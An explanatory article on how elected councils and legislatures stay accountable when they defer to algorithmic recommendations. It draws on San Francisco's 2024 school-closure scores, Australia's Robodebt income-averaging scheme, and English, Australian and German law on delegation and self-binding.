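# Accountability of elected bodies that defer to algorithmic recommendations

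## What it means for an elected body to defer to an algorithm

Legislatures and councils sometimes base a decision on the output of a formula or a computer program. For example, a city council might have more classrooms than its pupils need and too little money. Its staff score every school, a program applies cut-offs to the scores, and the council receives a list of eleven schools to close. If the councillors vote for the list, those schools close, even though they may never have compared any of them with a nearby school.

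San Francisco's elected Board of Education came close to deferring to an algorithm in 2024. The city's school district, SFUSD (2024), published a list of 13 schools that met its criteria for closing or merging. Eleven were elementary schools or schools running up to eighth grade. Each had fewer than 260 pupils and fell in the lower half of a composite score, which gave 50% of its weight to equity, 25% to "excellence" (measures such as school climate and academic results) and 25% to the use of resources. The other two were high schools with fewer than 400 pupils, and the district did not use the score for them. The board planned to vote on 10 December but did not. The superintendent, Matt Wayne, resigned on 18 October, and KQED (2024) reported that the board's president had announced a halt to the closures.

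An elected body is a parliament, legislature, council or school board whose members are elected by the public and decide by voting. A recommendation is an algorithm's output that proposes a decision the body has the power to take or refuse. Deference means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without weighing the matter independently. A councillor who votes for a recommended list of schools because "the data" produced it has deferred, while one who studies the list, visits the schools and concludes that the list is right has agreed with it. Someone watching the vote could not tell which councillor had deferred, because the difference lies in their reasons.

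### Four grades of deference

A council's rules can give a recommendation more or less force.

| Grade | What happens to the list of schools | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The council may adopt the list, change it or ignore it. No school closes without a vote. | The council |
| Follow or explain | The council may depart from the list, but must publish its reasons if it does. | The council, which pays a price for disagreeing |
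| Effective unless voted down (a default rule) | The schools close on a set date unless a majority first votes to reject the list. | Those who designed the calculation, unless a majority of the council forms against the result |
| Automatic | The schools close once the program has run. No vote takes place. | Those who chose the calculation and supply its data; the council decided once, when it adopted the arrangement |

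The four arrangements work differently when a vote is tied. Suppose that four members of a nine-member council want the closures, four oppose them and one is absent. If the list is advice, the motion to adopt it fails and the schools stay open. Under a default rule, the same split defeats the motion to reject the list, and all eleven schools close. Under follow or explain, the council can do neither, because it has no majority to adopt the list or to approve a statement of reasons. Under the automatic arrangement, the members' views make no difference.

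Every grade of deference beyond advice rests on an earlier decision. If the council itself decided to follow future outputs, or to make departing from them harder, it engaged in self-binding. How far the law allows this, and whether a later majority can simply repeal the arrangement, depend on the country and the kind of body.

An elected body's formal degree of deference can understate how much discretion it has given up. In August, SFUSD (2024) called the scores a starting point for its staff's draft plans, and the board remained free to reject any proposal it received, so the scores were formally advice. But in October the district wrote that it would consider closing only schools that met its criteria. By the time of a vote, the score would already have narrowed the board's options, and a member who thought a different school should close would have had no worked-out plan to vote for.

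### What an outsider can check

The systems behind recommendations differ in how much an outsider can verify. If a system is a fixed, published formula, anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation and get the same result. San Francisco's composite score was designed as such a formula, combining ten measures with set weights into one number per school. On 8 October the district published an incorrect list of scores. It then corrected the list, apologised, and stated that outside researchers had validated the new figures and that the same schools still met the criteria. The mistake was embarrassing but easy to correct, because the calculation could be repeated. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) argues more broadly that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than humans are.

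Repeating a calculation cannot show whether its measures and weights are the right ones. In PPSSF's *Data Talk*, a column from a San Francisco parents' group, Philippe Marchand argued that no single combination of the numbers could fairly express how different neighbourhoods trade one value against another. He reported that observers had warned that closures under the chosen measures would fall overwhelmingly on low-income pupils, whatever weights the public picked in a survey. The district then made a political choice to change its equity measures and double their influence.

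An optimiser is a program that searches for the option that scores best on a stated objective. It might look for the eleven school closures that save a required sum while adding least to children's journeys. An outsider can confirm that the proposed set saves the money and can work out the extra travel. It is harder to check whether a better set exists, because a city with 100 schools has about 140 trillion ways to choose eleven of them. Some search methods prove that no better set exists, while others stop without a proof. A critic can still refute the claim that a set is the best by finding a single better one.

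The Stanford professor Francis Pearman ran a check of this sort on San Francisco's plan, which did not come from an optimiser. Of his 345 hypothetical closure scenarios, 88% did better on equity than the district's plan, Mission Local (2024) reported. Equity was one of several aims, though, and a scenario that beat the plan on equity may have saved less money or proved unworkable. Pearman still credited the plan with "a moderate level of equity". His comparison gave the public evidence for debating the plan, although it came out three days after the closure list.

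Such comparisons cannot determine what the objective should be. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that no established science determines what a society should optimise for, and they call a single goal a gross over-simplification of social life. A council that adopts the best-scoring plan therefore also adopts someone's judgement of what makes a plan best.

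Language models are harder to check. A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces answers or drafts and can state false things fluently. Asked which schools to close, it may return a persuasive paper with enrolment figures and reasons. An outsider can look up each figure, but repeating the request is less useful than rerunning a formula because the answer may change. Part of this variation is deliberate, since models normally choose each word with some randomness, which operators control through a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so the same request should produce the same text.

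In practice, a language model often does not give the same answer to the same prompt, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to server traffic. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and batch size affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change one word, and everything after it may then differ. *GYROval* (2026) cites the laboratory's test of a large model at temperature zero, in which 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts. With special software, all the runs produced the same text, but such software slows the system by roughly a third, and hosted services do not guarantee identical answers.

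A model can change its wording without changing its recommendation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured two small models at temperature zero and found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for one and 9% for the other, though the wording overlapped heavily. Altering the input raised those shares to 57% and 27%, which should worry a council more, since two officials will rarely phrase a question identically. If the council saves the exact request, the model version and the reply, outsiders can see what it saw. But even a perfectly repeatable answer would establish only that the text came from that model, not why the model produced it or whether the schools should close.

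### Accountability when the forum is the electorate

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a council that puts all its data online is transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine the data. Consulting residents beforehand does not count either, because an account concerns past conduct. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they must be possible but need not occur.

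Elected bodies are usually the forum in this framework. Civil servants answer to a minister and the minister answers to parliament, so an agency that runs a rule-following program, as Australia's did in the welfare-debt scheme known as Robodebt, has elected politicians above it. When a council defers to an algorithm, it is the actor and its main forum is the electorate, though Bovens writes only that representatives render account to voters "in some sense" at election time.

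Voters cannot summon a council to a hearing. They judge several years of decisions with a single vote, and the pupils of a closed school have no vote. Journalists end up asking many of the questions. *Meet the school board candidates* (Boehm, 2026) reports whether eight people running for three seats on San Francisco's board said they supported closures or mergers in 2029-30. Their answers help voters predict what a candidate will do, but they do not explain what the board did with the list in 2024. Courts and auditors can provide some of the accountability that elections do not, where the law gives them a say.

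A program holds no office it could lose, so accountability has to fall on people, and there may be many of them. Dennis Thompson (2004) named this difficulty in *The Problem of Many Hands*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In San Francisco, residents answered a survey about the weights, the district picked the measures, outside researchers validated the scores, the superintendent presented the list and the board would have voted on it. The board could have pointed to the data, the researchers to the weights and the district to the survey. In the end, the person who left was an appointed official, after what KQED described as a botched closure rollout, a hiring fiasco and a worsening budget crisis.

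Thompson does not think the problem is hopeless, because he holds people responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Members who vote to adopt a recommendation help cause the outcome. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues that competent officials should anticipate common patterns of fault in organisations, even if they could not have foreseen the particular error. Wrong figures in a data set are a very common fault, so a councillor who never asked whether anyone had checked the scores has a weak excuse. Members who had no vote because the arrangement was automatic seem to have a better defence, that of compulsion, but it does not excuse those who set up the arrangement or could have repealed it but did not.

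Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign accountability when many people contribute to a decision, known as the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual for his or her own part. The second option suits a council poorly because no one member commands the rest. Individual accountability works well as long as there is a recorded vote. But under a default rule, an algorithm's recommendation to close schools can take effect if nobody calls a vote, leaving no record of which councillors supported it.

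### Explanation, reversibility and responsibility

An elected body that defers to an algorithm still owes the public an explanation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that people who govern must be able to explain their decisions to the community that authorises them, well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. Scholars more often start from the individual whom a decision affects, but Lazar's focus on the community suits a council better, because a programme of closures concerns the whole city as well as the families at eleven schools. The duty covers the rules, the data and the identity of those who decided, but not every technical detail of a complex model.

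A body passes the test for explanation if such a citizen, using what it has published, could state what rule or objective produced the recommendation, which data went into it, who chose them, and why the body accepted the result. San Francisco's district did fairly well on the rule, since a resident could work out that an elementary school with 260 pupils was safe whatever its score. A body that defers is most likely to leave out why it accepted the result. A councillor who voted to close a school still has to explain the vote, because a score in the bottom half explains only why the school is on the list.

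Reversibility is the legal and practical ability to undo a decision, or to stop following the system. Lazar compares public authorisation to consent, which people can withdraw, and withdrawing it means little if nothing can change afterwards. A case passes if the present majority can abandon the system by an ordinary vote and can also undo what it has already adopted within a reasonable time and at a bearable cost. A council may be able to scrap its scoring formula in an evening but unable to reopen a school it has closed. San Francisco halted its school closures before any pupil had moved, though Axios' *SFUSD seeks reset after superintendent Matt Wayne resigns* (2024) noted that they might return after the 2025-26 school year. The district had considered turning two of the campuses into early education centres, and reversing the closures after that would have meant finding the building,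 the teachers and the children again.

Elected bodies need to settle responsibility in advance. Thompson expects that nobody will do anything about a failure if everyone is responsible for it, or if no one is. Thompson proposes designating particular people as overseers, who monitor how the organisation works and make or recommend changes. In an elected body, an outsider should be able to say, before anything has gone wrong, who answers for the choice of system, who answers for the accuracy of its data and output, and which members voted to adopt the recommendation or the arrangement that gave it effect. Each of them must also have had the power to act. A data officer who takes the blame for weights that the council chose does not meet this standard. A council leader who "takes full responsibility" and carries on as before does not meet it either, and Thompson remarks that this ritual often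 cuts short the search for the people who were responsible.

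## Australia's Robodebt: an algorithm that applies a rule in administration

Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019. A computer program compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with tax office figures, and the government then demanded money from people who could not explain the difference. No elected member voted on any of these debts. The program operated within an agency, and Parliament had already set in law how to calculate benefits, so courts and tribunals could check the program's results against the law.

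### How income averaging produced false debts

The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Under simplified rules invented for this example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of fortnightly earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

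| Per fortnight | Actual income | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit due on the averaged income | Alleged overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed | None |
| Last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 | A$450 |

The alleged overpayment comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although the woman owes nothing. The tax office has the correct figure for her annual income, and she has reported her fortnightly income correctly. The error comes entirely from assuming that she earned the money evenly.

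Averaging is harmless for someone whose pay never varies, but it can produce a false debt for people with irregular work, even if they claimed benefit all year, because a benefit cannot fall below zero. Under the same invented rules, a man who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is due no benefit for the first and A$500 for the second. Averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 and a benefit of only A$50 in each fortnight, so A$400 of the A$500 he properly received looks like an overpayment.

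When there was a mismatch, the government first asked the person to explain it. Anyone who did not supply enough information then owed the amount calculated by averaging. Officials collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, the scheme went back to the 2010-11 financial year. Some people therefore needed payslips from about five years earlier to disprove a debt that the government had never established.

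### The court cases and the cost

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The scheme also failed as a savings measure. The government expected it to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to the inquiry's figures reported by InQld (2023).

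In November 2019 Deanna Amato, whom the government had pursued for a debt, obtained a Federal Court declaration that the debt was invalid. The government had conceded the case, so there was no contested trial. A later official statement, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, describes the outcome as a finding that the whole scheme was unlawful. The orders dealt only with Amato's debt, but the government's concession removed the basis for every debt that rested on averaging alone.

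A class action had begun in the same month. The court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* says the money represented interest and included legal costs. The government also agreed not to pursue certain group members for invalid debts.

That settlement did not last, because the Royal Commission published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal, alleging that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties agreed on new terms in 2025, and Beach approved them on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. This includes A$475 million for compensation and up to A$60 million for administration,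 with the rest for legal costs.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000 and the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill to stop tax and benefit rules from reducing the compensation (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individually assessed claims should begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

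Robodebt was only partly reversible. The government could stop the program at once and refund what it had taken, but it could not undo all the harm done in the meantime. The new settlement, for example, provides for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, where a false debt had materially contributed to the death.

### What the Royal Commission found

The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Her July 2023 report traces the fault to decisions people made before the program began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not fit legislation based on actual fortnightly income. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, wanted to use averaging anyway.

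In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed a minute that recorded the need for a change in the law. Within two weeks officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that omitted both averaging and the legal risk, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. In the passages that Beach quotes, Holmes found that Morrison knew the scheme still relied on averaging, "chose not to inquire" why the legal objection had disappeared, and allowed Cabinet to be misled.

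Holmes also found that Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected the findings against them. The report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes dishonesty and collusion by officials to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

Holmes concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. It ran for almost three more years, even though the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions about individuals, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Each ruling settled only one person's case and did not change the program.

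### When a computer's decision counts as the Secretary's

Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, as the Federal Register of Legislation published it in 2019, lets the Secretary, the department's most senior official, arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the Secretary could make. The programs must remain under the Secretary's control, and each decision they make counts as the Secretary's own.

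This rule gives the computer's decision legal force and prevents the department from arguing that nobody made the decision. A person with a false debt can challenge it in the same way as a debt that an official calculated by hand.

Section 6A cannot make an unlawful decision lawful. If the Secretary has no power to claim a debt based on averaging, neither does a program acting in the Secretary's name. Elsewhere in the Act, Parliament told the Secretary to consider the need to apply policy in accordance with the law and with due regard to the tribunal's decisions. Robodebt continued after repeated defeats in the tribunal, which is hard to reconcile with that instruction.

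Legal attribution of a decision is also a poor guide to who is to blame. The law treats the Secretary as having made hundreds of thousands of debt decisions, which one person could not have considered and which nobody did. Several officials, two departments and their ministers shared responsibility for Robodebt's design, which is the problem of many hands that Thompson described. The amended class action accused five senior officials of misfeasance in public office, meaning a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. Because the case settled, no court decided whether any of them was liable, and the public will pay the compensation.

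Some newer provisions go further. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII) allows the responsible person to replace a computer's decision if satisfied that it is incorrect. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal bills, advises agencies to nominate someone by title as ultimately responsible, usually a minister or the agency head.

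### Applying a rule and making one

Robodebt's program was supposed to apply a rule that Parliament had made, but in effect it applied a different one, which treated a person's income in any fortnight as one twenty-sixth of their annual income. Because Parliament's rule existed, critics could show that averaging departed from the law without having to show that it was bad policy, and an affected person could ask a tribunal to cancel the debt.

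Suppose instead that ministers had taken the department's advice and asked Parliament to authorise averaging. If Parliament had agreed, the woman in the example would have legally owed A$5,850. The same arithmetic would have been just as unfair to her, but a tribunal would have had to uphold the debt. Unless she could find a constitutional objection, she could only have complained to her representative that Parliament had made a bad rule, or voted for someone else.

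A legislature that adopts an algorithm's recommendation is usually in this second position. No existing statute determines whether a benefit should fall by 50 or 60 cents for each dollar earned, and the choice affects every claimant. If members take the figure from an optimiser, a mistake by the program or a poor objective does not make the resulting Act invalid. The limits on what a legislature can enact come mainly from constitutions and human-rights law, which vary by country. Germany's constitutional court, for instance, has required parliament to justify how it calculated benefits.

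Legal accountability can be slow, and elections still matter for agencies. Robodebt lasted more than four years despite legal advice, adverse rulings and a statute that contradicted it. The most thorough account of what went wrong came from the Royal Commission, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes as a key election commitment of the government that set it up. Voters therefore helped to create the inquiry that questioned the ministers. But the legal standard gave hundreds of thousands of people a claim to their money whichever party won.

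By avoiding legislation, the scheme's sponsors also avoided public scrutiny of averaging. A bill to authorise the method would have had to describe it, and members, journalists and welfare groups could have worked through an example like the one above before anyone received a letter.

### Councils that apply rules and agencies that make them

The distinction is between types of decision, which do not always match types of institution. Elected councillors in England decide many planning applications themselves. They must follow the local development plan unless other relevant considerations justify a departure. A refused applicant can appeal to a national inspector, who considers the proposal afresh. If the councillors had copied a program's recommendation, the applicant could therefore win without proving that the program was at fault. A neighbour who opposes an approval can only ask a court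 whether the council acted lawfully.

The same councillors make a rule when they adopt the development plan, which may determine where thousands of homes are built. An inspector examines the draft, but a resident who objects to its priorities cannot appeal individually, as an applicant can. A council that used one program to draft the plan and another to assess applications would therefore have to justify the two differently, by defending the plan's aims and by showing that the result of an application was consistent with the plan and the facts of the site.

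Some legislation instead leaves an official to decide what is reasonable or in the public interest, so there may be no single right answer with which to compare a program's output. A program that always answers the question the same way in effect supplies a rule that the legislature left open. It may also lead the agency to fetter its discretion, which is the legal fault of letting a policy settle a choice that an official must make personally. OPC warns that Senate committees look for this problem when a bill permits automated decisions.

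Australia's aged-care system shows how the legal check can weaken. Since November 2025, human assessors have collected information about older people's needs, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has used it to set their level of funding. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had worsened were given less support, and that assessors could not override the result. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time a Senate inquiry examined the matter.

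The fault here differs from Robodebt's, where the law referred to a fact, a person's fortnightly income, and the program got it wrong. If the law instead makes the tool's classification decisive, a person can still appeal, and the reviewer can check whether the assessor entered the right information. But the reviewer has little independent basis for deciding that the person needs more care than the tool allows.

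A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would openly extend automation to such judgements. It would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The University of Technology Sydney published a critique (UTS, 2026) objecting that the bill would also remove many of the protections that apply when a person decides. A minister who chose the program's criteria would be making policy for everyone in the scheme, much as a legislature does, but without a vote on each criterion.

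### Reform in Australia and the United Kingdom in 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. More than three years later, neither exists. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* records that a public consultation on the framework drew over 40 submissions. iTnews reported that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework.

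Australia's national information regulator, the OAIC, looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. The regulator's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (OAIC, 2026) concerns a new duty in privacy law, due to start on 10 December 2026, to describe such uses in privacy policies. The duty will help people learn that a program was involved, but it will not give them a right to have someone correct the result.

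Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a broader bill on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that it would require humans to oversee high-risk decisions, with the power to override them, and would create a fast right of review. It would also generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which lists the bill as still before parliament. In aged care, the Senate passed a bill to put assessors' judgement above the tool, but the government settled on a narrower correction, which Chaney complained covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

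The United Kingdom has long had a counterpart to section 6A. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel argues that other duties still apply. Too little human oversight may amount to unlawful fettering or delegation, and a department that cannot explain an algorithm will struggle to show that it considered the effect on equality.

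Recent British reform has come mainly through data-protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, gives organisations more freedom to make significant decisions about people without human involvement, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. These new rights belong to people about whom a computer has made a decision, so a parent whose council votes for an algorithm's list of school closures could not use them to challenge the list. The Law Commission, which advises on reform in England and Wales, has also taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector.

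## What the law says about elected bodies binding themselves

Suppose that in 2027 an English council resolves to adopt, every year for ten years, whatever budget a program called Ledger recommends. Ledger is fictional and could be a fixed formula, an optimiser or a language model. The councillors hope that a long commitment will end their annual fights over the reserves. In 2031, after an election, Ledger recommends closing every library in the borough, and most of the new councillors object.

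They can argue that the old council had no power to bind them, that it could not hand its budget to a program, and that nobody can instruct an elected member how to vote. A national parliament that made the same promise would face only some of these objections, because it makes the statutes, whereas a council has only the powers that statutes give it.

### Binding a later majority

A legislature can usually repeal by ordinary vote any law that an earlier one passed the same way. The British Parliament cannot prevent this by declaring one Act superior to later ones. A 1919 law on compensation for compulsory purchase came close to doing so by providing that inconsistent provisions would have no effect. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), a property company relied on that clause to claim more compensation than a 1925 housing Act allowed. The Court of Appeal applied the 1925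 Act because Parliament cannot dictate the form of later legislation.

A Ledger Act of 2027 could not bind later MPs either. They could repeal it in 2031, or pass an Act with different spending figures, which would normally prevail over the older one. Since *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), English judges have treated some statutes as "constitutional" and required clear words to override them, but a majority that wants to leave Ledger could put those words in a new Act.

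If the majority in 2027 could fix the budget for 2031, an election in between would change the members but not the spending. Defenders of long commitments reply that governments have to keep promises to lenders and contractors, and the law protects some of those promises. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court accepted that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of the next, but it refused to let Georgia take back land that an earlier legislature had sold and later buyers had bought in good faith. A council that signs a ten-year contract for Ledger may likewise owe the supplier money if it leaves early, but the contract cannot oblige members to vote for Ledger's output. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* names contracts and rigid policies as ways a public authority can unlawfully bind itself.

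A legislature might instead let its successors change a law but prescribe how they must do it, for example by a two-thirds vote or a referendum. Lawyers call this a "manner and form" requirement. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish its upper house or to repeal the requirement itself. After an election, the new majority passed bills to do both without holding one. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) that the bills needed a referendum.

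The requirement held because a higher law supported it. A British Act of 1865 obliged colonial legislatures to follow the prescribed manner and form when they changed their own constitution, powers or procedure. The Australia Act 1986 keeps a similar rule for state parliaments. If New South Wales adopted Ledger and required a referendum to abandon it, a court would have to decide whether a bill to do so concerned the parliament's powers or only public money.

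Britain has no comparable higher law. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 allowed an early election if two-thirds of all MPs voted for one, or after the government lost a vote of confidence. On 28 October 2019 the government's motion for an election won 299 votes but needed 434. The next day the House of Commons passed a short bill for a December election, which needed only a simple majority, by 438 votes to 20. In *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), some judges suggested that Parliament might be able to bind itself to hold a referendum before passing certain laws, but the decision did not depend on this point.

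Secure entrenchment therefore needs a constitution, or some other law that an ordinary majority cannot change. Germany's limits on government borrowing are in its constitution, the Basic Law, so relaxing them in March 2025 required a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Even a constitutional amendment might not be enough for Ledger. In a 2011 case about rescue measures for the euro area, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the Bundestag, the elected chamber, must keep control of fundamental budget decisions and may not submit to an automatic financial mechanism that has no limit and that it can no longer influence. The court based this on the principle of democracy, which cannot be amended under the Basic Law. The judgment concerned guarantees for other countries' debts, but a ten-year promise to adopt unknown budgets has much the same defect.

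The English council is the least able to bind itself. Its resolution is not a law, and a later meeting can rescind it. Many councils' standing orders impose a small manner-and-form rule: members cannot reopen a decision for six months unless a set number of them sign a notice. But the council can amend its standing orders too. More importantly, Parliament requires councils to set a budget every year, so a vote taken in 2027 cannot fulfil the duty that falls due in 2031.

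### Whether an English council can hand over its budget

Even the council of 2027 may not have been free to follow Ledger for its own first year. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972, published on the official legislation site as *Arrangements for discharge of functions by local authorities* (1997), lets a council arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority to carry out its functions. The list does not include computer programs. An officer who awards small grants under delegated powers may consult Ledger, but the officer must still make the decision.

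Councils cannot delegate their main tax decision, even to an officer. A later text of the same section, *Arrangements for discharge of functions by local authorities* (2010), reserves to the authority itself the levying of a rate, the local property tax that preceded council tax. The Local Government Finance Act 1992 applies a similar rule to council tax, so the full council has to approve the main budget calculations and set the tax. A resolution that Ledger's figures "shall be" the budget would give a program a decision that the council may not delegate to its finance director.

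Suppose, then, that the councillors do vote each year, but on the understanding that they will pass whatever Ledger recommends. The decision is formally theirs, but the courts would ask whether they really made it. In the leading case, *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, a housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract minerals from certain farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected. *Delegation of Functions*, by the barrister Matt Hutchings (2016), cites the case for the principle that whoever holds a power must address their own mind to its use. The housing minister could have given his colleague's opinion great weight, but he was wrong to let it decide the matter. A council that treats Ledger's budget as final makes the same mistake.

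Following advice every time is not in itself unlawful. Hutchings describes a 1976 challenge to the Greater London Council (GLC), which licensed cinemas to show films that the British Board of Film Censors had passed. The GLC had never banned a film that the board had approved, but the Court of Appeal found no improper delegation because the council's rules allowed it to ban one. By that reasoning, following Ledger's recommendations every time for ten years could be lawful if the members could have voted otherwise each time and knew it.

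A 2005 case went further in favour of automatic rules. The Audit Commission, which rated councils' performance, automatically marked a council as "weak" if a separate inspectorate gave its social services no stars. Ealing council objected that the commission had merely adopted someone else's findings. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule because the inspectorate was expert, its weighting system was transparent and objective, and the commission had in effect adopted those weightings. The ruling helps a council whose Ledger is a published formula, because members can examine and adopt its weights, much more than a council that uses a language model, which has no published weighting of libraries against roads. The case also concerned only a performance rating, which is a narrower matter than a whole budget.

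Members need enough information to exercise judgement. In a case about taxi licensing in Stratford-upon-Avon, the Court of Appeal found a cabinet's decision flawed because its members had received too little information about the discussion in the committee advising them. They did not have to study every argument, but they needed to know the main ones. A budget paper that gives Ledger's totals but omits the alternatives and the case against closing the libraries would probably fail this test.

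The rule against fettering discretion covers policies that a body makes for itself. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the ministry refused an investment grant to a company that had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, because the cylinders cost about £20 each and the ministry's policy excluded items costing less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. A public body may have a policy, even one so precise that it amounts to a rule, if it will listen to anyone with something new to say. The council could therefore resolve that it will "normally" adopt Ledger's budget, as long as it reads the library users' petition with an open mind, but the word "whatever" in the ten-year resolution prevents it from considering the petition in that way.

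Two cases about local taxes come closer to the councillors' situation. In 1981 Labour won control of the Greater London Council (GLC) on a manifesto that promised to cut public transport fares by a quarter. The council made the cut and charged the London boroughs for it, even though ratepayers would also have to cover a large loss of government grant. In *Bromley v GLC*, the House of Lords held the scheme unlawful. The judges relied mainly on the transport statute and the council's duty to ratepayers, but several, including Lord Diplock, added that members must not regard a manifesto as irrevocably binding. Councillors who won their seats by promising to obey Ledger could count the promise as a reason to support its budget, but they would still have to consider the budget's effects and anything that had changed since the election.

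In *R v Waltham Forest LBC, ex parte Baxter* (1988), ratepayers challenged a steep rise in the rates that Labour councillors had agreed at a private party meeting. Some councillors who had opposed the rise at the meeting then voted for it in the council. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision because councillors may give great weight to party loyalty if they still make the final choice themselves. A councillor who rebelled risked losing the party whip but would have stayed on the council. Similarly, a councillor with doubts about Ledger's budget could vote for it because consistently following its recommendations seems more important than winning one argument. The comparison is imperfect because party colleagues are elected and a doubter can try to persuade them at the meeting.

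Bromley and Baxter differ in the councillors' state of mind, which a court has to infer from resolutions, reports and minutes. Bill Cordingley (2026), in *AI in local decision-making*, warns councils that calling a system "advisory" will rarely be enough, because a court will look at how they make decisions in practice. If a council had resolved in advance to adopt whatever Ledger produced, that resolution would be the best evidence against it.

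Winning such a case may change little. Courts can refuse a remedy if a properly made decision would very likely have had the same outcome, and Hutchings notes that authorities often respond to a challenge by retaking the decision properly. The councillors could hold a real debate, vote for Ledger's figures again and close the libraries lawfully.

### Butler's criticism

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, Butler (2025) argues that English delegation law has become too permissive to keep important choices with accountable people. Courts focus on who makes the final decision, so a recommendation can heavily influence the result without counting as unlawful delegation. In a case about student visas, for instance, the Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation to colleges because immigration officers still made the final decision, even though a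 college's acceptance of a student was strong evidence in the application.

Courts also tend to treat a power as one that an official may delegate entirely or not at all. Judges infer that delegation must be lawful because no minister can personally decide thousands of cases, and as a result others also make the few decisions that the minister could have made. Courts rarely question which official within a department received the task. They are much stricter about delegation to private companies, but a department can get around this by having an official approve the company's output.

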